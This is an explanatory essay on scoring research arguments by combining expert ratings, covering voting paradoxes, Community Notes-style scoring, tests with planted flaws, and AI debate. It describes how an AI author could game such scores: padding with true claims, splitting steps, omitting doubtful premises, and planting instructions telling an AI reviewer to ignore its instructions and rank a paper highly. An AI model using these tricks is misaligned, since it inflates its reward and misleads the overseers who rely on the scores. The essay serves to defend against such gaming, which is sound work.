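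List also worked out how good raters have to be to avoid the conflict. Suppose P and Q are both true, and raters judge each premise correctly more than half the time but less than √0.5, or about 71%, of the time. The probability of a conflict then approaches 1 as the panel grows. At 65%, for example, a large panel will almost certainly have a majority for each premise, but only about 42% of its members (0.65²) will get both right and accept C. If raters are right more than 71% of the time, the conflict disappears in large panels. It also disappears if a premise is false, provided that raters do better than chance.

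Longer arguments require better raters. With *k* premises, the bound rises to the *k*th root of 0.5, which is 79% for three premises and 93% for ten.

These results assume that a rater's errors about P and Q are unrelated. If people who are right about one premise are usually right about the other, conflicts are much rarer. The model also assumes that raters judge independently of one another, which is doubtful for members of the same school and for AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of language models on a panel were so closely correlated that the panel was worth only 2.0 to 2.4 independent votes.

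Some evidence suggests that similar patterns occur in real votes. List cites a study of three related environmental propositions in a 1990 California referendum. Voters accepted two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of those sampled had chosen that combination.

### Why no voting rule avoids the problem

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that a better voting rule can't remove the problem altogether. When a group gives yes-or-no judgements on connected claims, such as P, Q and "P and Q", no rule can meet all of these demands:

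- The rule works for any combination of views, as long as each rater's own views are complete and consistent.
- Every rater has the same weight.
- The verdict on each claim depends only on the votes on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.
- The group always ends up with a verdict on every claim, and the verdicts are consistent and include whatever follows from them.

A panel therefore has to give something up. It could try to narrow its disagreements by discussion. Majority voting is safe if an odd number of raters can line up so that, on every claim, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. The majority verdicts then match the middle rater's. Schools that differed only in how sceptical they were would line up this way. Dana, Emil and Farah don't, because Emil and Farah doubt different things.

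The panel could also let a chair decide, or require a larger majority. With three claims, accepting only verdicts backed by more than two thirds of the raters prevents contradictions. A panel of three would then have to be unanimous, and these raters disagree about each of P, Q and C, so they would have no verdicts to report.

### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

The remaining option is to treat some claims differently from others. In premise-based voting, the panel votes on P and Q and derives its verdict on C from the results. In conclusion-based voting, it votes only on C. Dana, Emil and Farah would accept C under premise-based voting and reject it under conclusion-based voting.

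Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, compared how often a panel finds the truth by voting on the premises and by voting on the conclusion. If the panel has to be right about C for the right reasons, voting on the premises is always at least as good, because the majority that is right about P can be different people from the majority that is right about Q, whereas voting on the conclusion needs a single majority that is right about both.

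If only the verdict on C matters, the result depends on the case. The table applies their model to three raters who each judge each premise correctly 60% of the time.

| Facts | Premise-based vote is right about C | Conclusion-based vote is right about C |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q are both true | 42% | 30% |
| Only one is true | 77% | 85% |
| Neither is true | 88% | 93% |

If each premise has an even chance of being true, conclusion-based voting is slightly more accurate, at 73% to 71%, because lucky mistakes help more when raters vote on C itself. For example, a rater who wrongly rejects P and wrongly accepts Q still correctly rejects C. Bovens and Rabinowicz found that conclusion-based voting does best with few raters, low competence and premises that are unlikely to be true. Otherwise, premise-based voting is usually more accurate, and it is almost always right with a large enough panel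 of independent raters who do better than chance.

Two considerations favour voting on the conclusion when experts rate alignment papers. First, the panels are likely to be small, and a bridge premise such as Q may well be false. Second, *Optimal Decision Rules for the Discursive Dilemma* proposes choosing a rule by the relative weight given to false acceptances and false rejections, and the two differ in how much harm they do. Wrongly accepting that a model has lost its disposition to deceive could lead someone to deploy a dangerous system, while wrongly rejecting that claim would mostly mean doing more research.

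Premise-based voting gives much more usable reasons for the panel's verdict. Anyone who doubts the verdict can see that it rests on P and Q and can challenge either. If the panel votes only on C and rejects it, the author doesn't learn what to fix, and the panel can't supply a reason afterwards by majority vote, because most of its members accept each premise.

But raters can manipulate a vote on premises more easily than a vote on the conclusion. Emil accepts P and rejects C. Farah rejects P, so P has a majority only with Emil's vote, and he can block C by pretending to reject P too. *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* confirms that conclusion-based voting is less vulnerable to manipulation, and that premise-based voting is safe only if raters care about the reasons the group adopts and not just the outcome. A false vote against P would also corrupt the record of what experts believe about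 the measurement.

The result of a premise-based vote can also depend on where the mapper divides the argument. Suppose a different panel agrees that either of the paper's two lines of support would be enough to establish C if it held. One rater accepts only the test results, another accepts only the probe results, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three raters reject each line, so a vote on the lines rejects C, even though two of the three think the paper establishes it. When a premise-based vote conflicts with the majority's view of the conclusion, it is more lenient than most raters if the premises work jointly, and harsher if the lines are separate.

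### When raters also disagree about the step

So far, Dana, Emil and Farah have all accepted that P and Q together establish C. Suppose Dana now notices that Q is about a changed disposition, while C is the claim that M removed the disposition. She still accepts P and Q but no longer accepts that they establish C. Emil and Farah still think C would follow if P and Q were true.

| Rater | P | Q | Step from P and Q to C | C |
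|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Emil | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Farah | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on the step as a third item and derives its verdict from the results, it accepts a conclusion that every member rejects. List describes the same pattern for arguments with three premises. Leaving the step out of the vote doesn't help, because the panel would then have to assume that the step holds.

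Peer reviewers who give a paper the same marks for qualities such as novelty and experiments can still recommend different decisions, because they weigh those qualities differently. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) describes this as a major source of inconsistency in peer review. It proposes learning from many reviews how the community as a whole turns marks into recommendations, and applies this method to reviews from a 2017 AI conference. *No Agreement Without Loss* (Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) calls the problem commensuration bias and finds a trade-off between some of the formal properties the method was meant to have and its ability to capture what most reviewers agree on.

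A learned rule makes sense when reviewers differ only in how much they value novelty. Using one to discount Dana's objection would be a mistake, because part of the panel's job is to judge whether changing a disposition amounts to removing it. If most of her colleagues overlook the difference, a rule learned from their ratings will reproduce that error.

### Scores that reward agreement between opponents

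Another way to combine ratings is to give more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, does this. Users write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and a note appears publicly only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful.

The system infers viewpoints from past ratings. *Community Notes*, Meta's page about its own version of the system, gives an example in which Alex and Harshita rate five notes on football videos helpful and Maria rates all five unhelpful. If all three later rate another football note helpful, Maria's agreement with the other two is more informative than their agreement with each other.

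Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core formula, which predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n*:

$$r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u\cdot f_n$$

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and *i<sub>u</sub>* is how generous this user is. The product *f<sub>u</sub>* · *f<sub>n</sub>* is positive when the note suits the user's viewpoint and negative when it doesn't. The note's score is *i<sub>n</sub>*, which is what remains after the other terms are accounted for. The method attributes as much of the variation as it can to viewpoint, so a note that only one side likes gets a large *f<sub>n</sub>* rather than a high score.

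We can apply the same formula to claims in a paper. Suppose the raters belong to two schools, with *f<sub>u</sub>* equal to 1 for one school and −1 for the other, every rater is equally generous, and *μ* is 0.5. A rating of 1 means the rater accepts the claim, and 0 means the rater rejects it.

| Item | First school | Second school | Score, *i<sub>n</sub>* | Viewpoint, *f<sub>n</sub>* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
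| P2: after training, the model deceives on 4% of the prompts. | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| U1: low deception on the prompts shows a changed disposition. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C: M removes the disposition to deceive. | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

On a claim list, such scores favour bland premises. Both schools accept the six background statements, the four measurements and the claim that M reduces deception on the test prompts, so these eleven entries get the highest score, while C gets a low one. The disagreement about U1 doesn't count, because U1 isn't on the list. Adding *μ* back to each score and averaging over the twelve entries gives (11 × 1 + 0.25) ÷ 12, or 0.94. The paper scores well for agreement between schools even though the schools disagree about the inference its conclusion depends on.

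Training on such scores could make this worse. Li and colleagues propose rewarding a language model for writing notes with a high predicted *i<sub>n</sub>*, but warn that a model that only maximised this number would quickly find a "safe, bland optimum", so they suggest also rewarding notes that are novel in style or research. They also warn that a model might learn to write notes that persuade all sides without being accurate.

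The best defence of these scores is that raters can apply them to the steps and the main conclusion as well as to claim lists. U1 is then the item that divides the schools most. If the main conclusion's score caps the overall score, agreement on background claims can't make up for a disputed conclusion. This answers the objection about bland premises, provided that the map includes the contested bridge premise.

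An author can still raise the score by claiming less, so the pressure towards bland conclusions remains. Readers also can't tell from a low score which school is right. If a new school is right that some kind of evidence is reliable, its best papers will score poorly until the other schools agree.

Schools may also disagree in more ways than one number can represent. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted X's Community Notes model, which places each viewpoint on a single dimension, to 212.9 million ratings. They found that adding a second dimension improved predictions of ratings the model hadn't seen. They interpret the original dimension as left versus right and the added one as trust in institutions.

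Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those with the least disagreement on the second dimension and 11.7% of those with the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Even so, a model with one line records them as having weak general appeal and omits that a particular group supports them. A single line also could not easily represent both Emil's doubt about tests and Farah's doubt about measurement.

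A small panel has too few ratings to estimate viewpoints this way. Andreou and Sirivianos kept only users with at least ten ratings and notes with at least five, and their model drew on about a million users. A panel can instead ask raters which school they belong to, average the ratings within each school and report those averages side by side. It should also report which schools had no rater, because the ratings can't show whether those schools would agree.

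### What to record from each rater

Each rater should give a percentage for every premise, every step and the main conclusion, and then name a crux. As before, raters should rate each step as if its premises were true. They should judge the conclusion directly, without calculating it from the other figures. The example record below covers only the test results, so its figure for C is the chance that those results establish C.

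| Rater | P | Q | Step | C | Crux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 90% | 90% | 40% | 32% | Whether any disposition to deceive remains |
| Emil | 90% | 20% | 90% | 16% | Whether the model recognises the test prompts |
| Farah | 20% | 90% | 90% | 16% | Whether the judges used one standard throughout |
| Average | 67% | 67% | 73% | 21% | |

Another commenter on *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* notes that using percentages instead of yes-or-no ratings reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Multiplying the average ratings for P, Q and the step gives 33%, while the average rating for C is 21%. That gap is much smaller than the one between a yes and a no, and both figures show that the panel doubts C.

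The score should use the raters' own figures for C, because combining the other columns gives C more support than any of these raters does. The ratings of premises and steps should accompany the score as reasons. If the averages for those columns imply a very different figure for C, the report to the author should mention the conflict and show the individual rows. It should do the same when schools differ widely on C, since averaging 90% and 10% gives a figure that neither school holds.

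Each rater's crux suggests a next step. Someone could address Farah's doubt by regrading the 1,000 answers without knowing which came from the trained model. Addressing Emil's would require testing the model on new prompts that it is unlikely to recognise as a test. The author could satisfy Dana without a new experiment by replacing "removes" with "changes".

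## How to test the score, and how an author could game it

Before anyone uses a score as a reward, they should check that it falls when an argument gets worse. Training pushes an AI author towards whatever raises the score, so the check has to cover both ordinary papers and ones written to exploit the scoring.

### A test with paired papers

The test starts with papers that experts agree are sound. An editor writes a flawed version of each paper by changing one place, much as MontageLie's false summaries differ from the correct ones only in the order of events. In half of the pairs, the editor replaces the main conclusion with one the evidence can't support. In the other half, the editor keeps the conclusion but removes a bridge premise that the original paper states and backs with evidence.

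A sound version of the invented paper reports the same measurements but concludes only that M reduces deception on new prompts written in the same way. It also states that the team drew the 500 test prompts at random from a large pool before training. This sampling premise rules out that the team picked prompts on which M already worked. The claim list has thirteen entries: the six background statements, P1 to P4, I, the sampling premise and the modest conclusion.

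| Version | List score if the grader rejects the unsupported conclusion | List score if the grader accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | no unsupported conclusion | 13/13, or 1.00 |
| Conclusion changed to C | 12/13, or 0.92 | 13/13, or 1.00 |
| Sampling premise removed | 11/12, or 0.92 | 12/12, or 1.00 |

Graders also make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly reject 5% of supported claims and correctly reject C 80% of the time. The sound version then has an expected score of 0.95, and the version that concludes C has an expected score of (12 × 0.95 + 0.20) ÷ 13, or 0.89. If different graders score the two versions and their errors are independent, the sound version scores higher 61% of the time and ties 27% of the time.

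The two versions in the pair with the missing premise are harder to tell apart. The modest conclusion is plausible, and nothing in the shorter list shows that a reason for it was removed. If graders reject it no more often than other true claims, both versions have an expected score of 0.95.

Raters should score the papers in three ways: by claim list, by a single judgement of how well the whole paper supports its conclusion, and by map. Each rater uses all three methods but sees only one version of any paper, since someone who read both would notice the edit. The mappers shouldn't know what the editor changed. Extra pairs should differ only in spelling or layout. If one version in these pairs regularly scores higher, the score depends on something other than the argument.

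The main result is how often the sound version wins, with a tie counting as half a win. The testers also record how closely raters agree and how many minutes each method takes, including drawing the map. If a map takes three times as long as a whole-paper judgement, it has to do better than the average of three such judgements.

A poor result for maps could mean that the mapper missed the flaw or that the raters did. *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (2026) proposes separating such errors in mathematics by comparing annotators who start from the raw text with others who receive a fixed list of items or a fixed breakdown of the argument. Testers here could give some raters a map that an expert has already corrected.

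Testers should set a pass mark before they see the results, such as a 90% win rate for each kind of flaw. An average over both kinds isn't enough, because an author trained on the score would make more of the kind of flaw the score misses.

### The nearest published comparisons

No published study appears to have compared all three methods on the same research papers. The closest test to the one above is in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025), which studied AI systems that write peer reviews. Dycke and Gurevych took 133 papers accepted at AI conferences and had a language model extract each paper's results, conclusions and findings, then break one of the links between them. In one paper, for example, the model changed a claim to beat certain earlier systems into a claim to beat "all existing models". This produced 391 flawed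 versions. Another 540 versions had only harmless edits, such as British spelling.

A good reviewer should have criticised the flawed versions more. Dycke and Gurevych measured the number of comments on soundness, the share of positive comments and the overall score. None of the twelve reviewing systems reacted significantly more to broken reasoning than to harmless edits on any of these measures. The measures could detect such a reaction, since they detected one from a simulated reviewer that mentioned each flaw and lowered its score. But the systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which are now well out of date.

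In checks on this dataset, three researchers judged whether each change broke the extracted argument and whether it made the paper less sound. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.46 out of 1 for the extracted argument and 0.20 for the paper. Experts may therefore agree more when someone has laid the argument out for them, though the two questions differ and the figures come from only 25 versions.

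Whole-paper judgement by AI has improved a great deal since then. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of 124 papers with reviews of the same papers by well-paid experts, which former journal editors considered unusually good. Human editors and an AI judge from another company both rated Claude's reviews better on every criterion, and Claude's reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. These results make whole-paper AI review a strong baseline for argument maps, but they don't show how often either kind of reviewer would catch a planted flaw, because King and Worthington didn't plant any.

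*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to comparing maps with whole-text judgement. It tested an AI judge on 80 pairs of AI-written research reports, on questions such as the future of Japan's elderly consumer market. The judge matched human preferences on 69 pairs (86.25%) when it worked partly from graphs of each report's claims and how they support one another, and on 67 (83.75%) when summaries replaced the graphs. A judge that read both reports whole also matched on 67. The two-pair difference could easily be due to chance.

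Wu and colleagues also altered 40 reports to make them better and 40 to make them worse, and people confirmed the direction of each change. The graph-based scores reflected 32 of the improvements but only 19 of the deteriorations. So a scoring method can agree with people's preferences most of the time and still miss about half of the deliberate damage to a text.

The nearest comparison for claim lists uses short factual answers. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) found that, on one dataset, AI judges were 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points more accurate when they judged each answer whole than when they judged it split into claims. Most of the advantage came from answers that the source only partly supported. On another dataset, splitting worked at least as well.

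### What an AI author would learn to do

An AI author can learn these tricks without intending to deceive. If papers with a certain feature happen to score well, training makes that feature more common.

The simplest way to game the score is to pad a paper with true claims. Eighteen extra background statements raised the invented paper's list score from 0.92 to 0.97. Capping the score at the support for the main conclusion removes most, but not all, of the benefit. If raters put that support at 0.95 and the list score is 0.92, the paper scores 0.92, and padding can still raise it to 0.95. The remedy is to count only the main conclusion and the claims that lead to it through a chain of arrows. In the invented paper these are P1 to P4, I and C, so the list score becomes 5/6, or 0.83, however much background the author adds.

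An author can also split one weak step into many small ones. Instead of jumping from the test prompts to C, the paper could go first to similar prompts, then to longer ones, then to conversations, and so on for fifteen steps. If each step has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that they all hold is 0.9<sup>15</sup>, or 21%. A rule that uses only the weakest step's score gives 90%. Multiplying gives the right answer if raters score each step accurately, but if they round 90% up to 97%, the product is 63%. To catch this, a rater who hasn't seen the intermediate steps should estimate how probable C is given only P1 and P2. If that estimate is far below the product, the mapper should merge the small steps and have them rated again as one.

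Leaving out a doubtful bridge premise raises an author's expected score whenever raters might miss the gap. Suppose a step gets 80% from raters who don't notice the gap and 30% from those who do. If they notice it 72.5% of the time, which is how often *MISSCI*'s annotators found known gaps in arguments that misused health studies, the author can expect about 44% by omitting the premise and 30% by stating it. Having two people look for gaps helps, though both may miss the same ones. The scheme can also remove the incentive by deducting about 19 points when raters find that the author left out an important premise. The score for a noticed gap then falls to 11%, so omitting the premise has an expected score of 0.725 × 11% + 0.275 × 80%, or about 30%, the same as stating it. The deduction should apply only to premises doubtful enough to belong on the map.

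An author could also put a strong conclusion in the abstract and a weaker one in the text, where a rater would find the careful claim and approve it. Mapping the abstract's version prevents this if the mapper copies it down before reading further. The author could then move the strong claim to the introduction, so raters should judge the strongest version anywhere in the paper.

An AI system can easily produce extra lines of support that share a flaw. For example, it could train three more probes and run all four on the same 500 prompts. If each probe result has a 48% chance of being sound, treating them as independent gives a 93% chance that at least one is. But if they all assume that the model behaves on those prompts as it does elsewhere, and that assumption has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is sound can't exceed 50%, however many probes are added. The cap should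 therefore stay at the best line's rating unless a rater has shown that the doubts about each line are separate.

If the rater is a language model, the author might also put instructions to it in the paper. A reader commenting on Blekhman, in *My Peer Review of The 1%*, gives the example of a sentence telling an AI reviewer to ignore its instructions and rank the paper highly. Removing hidden text before scoring partly defends against this, but having a person read the pages the model will see is better.

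These remedies only cover tricks that someone has thought of. PaperCritic, the model trained to write reviews, came to use "can you" in most of its points, although nobody meant to teach it that phrase. Developers should therefore repeat the paired test during training, starting with papers by the AI author. They should also pay a few experts to examine some of its papers at length, and keep their verdicts out of the reward. If the score keeps rising but the verdicts don't improve, the AI author is learning to get higher ratings without writing better papers, and training should stop.

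### Flaws that nobody can find

All of these remedies assume that a rater who looks hard enough can find the weak step, but research on AI debate suggests that this isn't always true. In debate, two AI systems argue about a question that is too hard for a person to judge directly. One breaks its case into smaller claims, the other disputes one of them, and they continue until the disputed claim is small enough for a human to judge. Researchers hoped that a false case must contain a false part, and that the opponent would lead the judge to it.

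In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a difficulty with this hope, called the obfuscated arguments problem, which they had met when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, although neither can say where. The honest debater can only reply that some step must be false, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument.

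*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. Suppose *x* is the product of two very large prime numbers. A quick test shows that *x* isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that *x* is prime, divides the numbers below it into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of the claims about ranges is false. To show which, the opponent would have to find a factor of *x*, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

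A large argument map could have the same problem. Suppose a map has 200 necessary steps, and the raters know that exactly one is wrong but suspect each equally. Each step deserves a rating of 99.5%. The weakest-step rule gives the conclusion 99.5%, and multiplying the ratings gives 37%. Adams's sum of doubts gives the correct answer, 0, because 200 doubts of 0.5% add up to 100%. But few people can tell a 0.5% doubt from a 0.05% one, and with doubts of 0.05% the same sum would guarantee the conclusion at least 90%. Spot checks don't help much either, because a rater who examines 20 steps at random has a 10% chance of including the wrong one, and may not recognise it.

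Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate in reply, which no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They break that subclaim down in the next round, which shows whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its earlier one. In the final round, human judgement replaces the estimates. The prover gains most when it has named the right direction and the estimate is far off.

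Suppose one of *q* subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 1/*q* chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 1/*q*, and the prover earns little for hiding the flaw.

The method needs a condition called stability, which means that small errors about the subclaims can't make a large difference to the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε* and however the errors are related,

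$$P(\text{wrong conclusion})\le\rho\,\varepsilon$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. If a random quarter of them are wrong, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong but the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so *ρ* is 4. For the map with 200 necessary steps, *ρ* is 200, because a 0.5% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong.

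An honest prover is guaranteed a reward only if it can find a stable argument and knows the answers to its subclaims. The guaranteed reward also shrinks as *ρ* grows. The stability condition makes the method less useful, because it leads the method to reject some correct arguments that are fragile. It doesn't make the method less safe, since a dishonest prover gains little on average even when its argument is unstable.

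These guarantees hold on average, not for every debate. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected it. They leave open how to train language models with the method in practice. It is also unclear how many research questions have stable arguments.

Approving 200 steps in an argument map doesn't amount to approving its conclusion. If every step is necessary, the map should be small enough for raters to check all of it, or the author should add further support that doesn't rely on the same assumptions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a computer to check proofs of mathematical claims, which can depend on every step, and keeping debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. A rater who distrusts a large map but can't find the fault should lower the rating of the conclusion, because lowering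 the rating of an arbitrary step would record a criticism the rater can't defend.

### A ranking made with claim trees

A commercial tool already grades papers using something like an argument map. QED Science, a company co-founded by the molecular biologist Oded Rechavi, launched q.e.d in October 2025. Tran reports in *q.e.d* that the tool turns a manuscript into a "claim tree", examines the logical connections between the claims and suggests new experiments or changes to the text. One biologist told Tran that it gave accurate advice on supporting a claim, while another called it "an average critical thinker". According to *q.e.d Science* (2025), from the biology preprint server bioRxiv, authors who post papers there can send them straight to the tool and usually get a report within about 30 minutes.

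In June 2026 QED Science went from advising authors to ranking their papers. It scored 57,455 bioRxiv preprints and published the top 574 as "The 1%". The company says that the score measures originality and validity, and that it is based on each paper's claims and evidence, not its writing style. It also says that the AI system doesn't see who wrote the paper or where they work.

The company supports the score with three studies of its own. All three compare the score with journal rank, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's papers. In *Does your paper really suck?*, Booeshaghi (2026) examines the studies in detail.

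| Study | Result | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Experts labelled 975 published papers limited, satisfactory or strong. | The score picked out the limited papers better than journal rank did (AUC 0.863 against 0.804), but was barely better at picking out the strong ones (0.782 against 0.774). | The company hasn't released the data or said whether the experts knew which journal each paper came from. |
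| The company compared the scores of 2,879 preprints with the rank of the journals that later published them. | The correlation was 0.63 overall, and ranged from 0.39 in systems biology to 0.78 in genetics. | If journal rank is a poor measure of quality, agreeing with it isn't evidence of a good one. |
| Fifteen experts compared pairs of papers on which the score and journal rank disagreed most. | Experts preferred the paper with the higher score about three times as often as the other. | The company reported only 70 of the 100 pairs, those with "confident" judgements, and didn't explain what that meant. |

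For the third study, the company reports a result of 75% of decisive cases, while *Can AI Judge Study Quality?* (Spichak, 2026) reports more than 64%. If the company's figure means 75% of the 70 reported pairs, the experts confidently sided with the score in about 52 of the original 100.

Critics object to using a single number, as well as to the evidence for this one. Blekhman argues that rigour, originality, scope and reproducibility are different qualities, and that no common scale covers both neuroscience and plant biology. He expects funders and hiring committees to use the number as a filter despite any caveats. He also considers journal rank too weak a baseline, since almost everyone agrees that it measures quality badly, and would prefer a comparison with independent expert review. A single number also doesn't show how a paper earned it. Spichak describes the score as a weighted combination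 of originality and validity, so without a cap, a striking idea could make up for weak support.

Booeshaghi found that about 1% of all the listed preprints made the top group, but only 3 of the 936 with an author in Africa and 11 of the 2,215 with an author in South America did. Blekhman found well-known American institutions near the top. Neither pattern proves that the score is biased. Rechavi told Spichak that prestigious institutions have more money and more established researchers, so they are more likely to produce high-quality work. Telling bias apart from a real difference in quality would require a measure of quality that doesn't come from the score. Rechavi also said that the code is proprietary, and conceded that the ranking was "provocative" and "not the best way to do it".

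None of the three studies tests whether the score responds to the argument. A paper from a strong laboratory may have a good conclusion, careful experiments and polished writing, so a score could match the experts' labels without measuring whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The paired test would separate these qualities, and the company could run it in days by giving the tool preprints in which one conclusion has been strengthened or one bridge premise removed. Users can upload a text to q.e.d and see its score, as Booeshaghi did with the company's own report on the score, which got 46 out of 100. An author, human or AI, could therefore revise and resubmit a draft until its score rises, whether or not the argument has improved.
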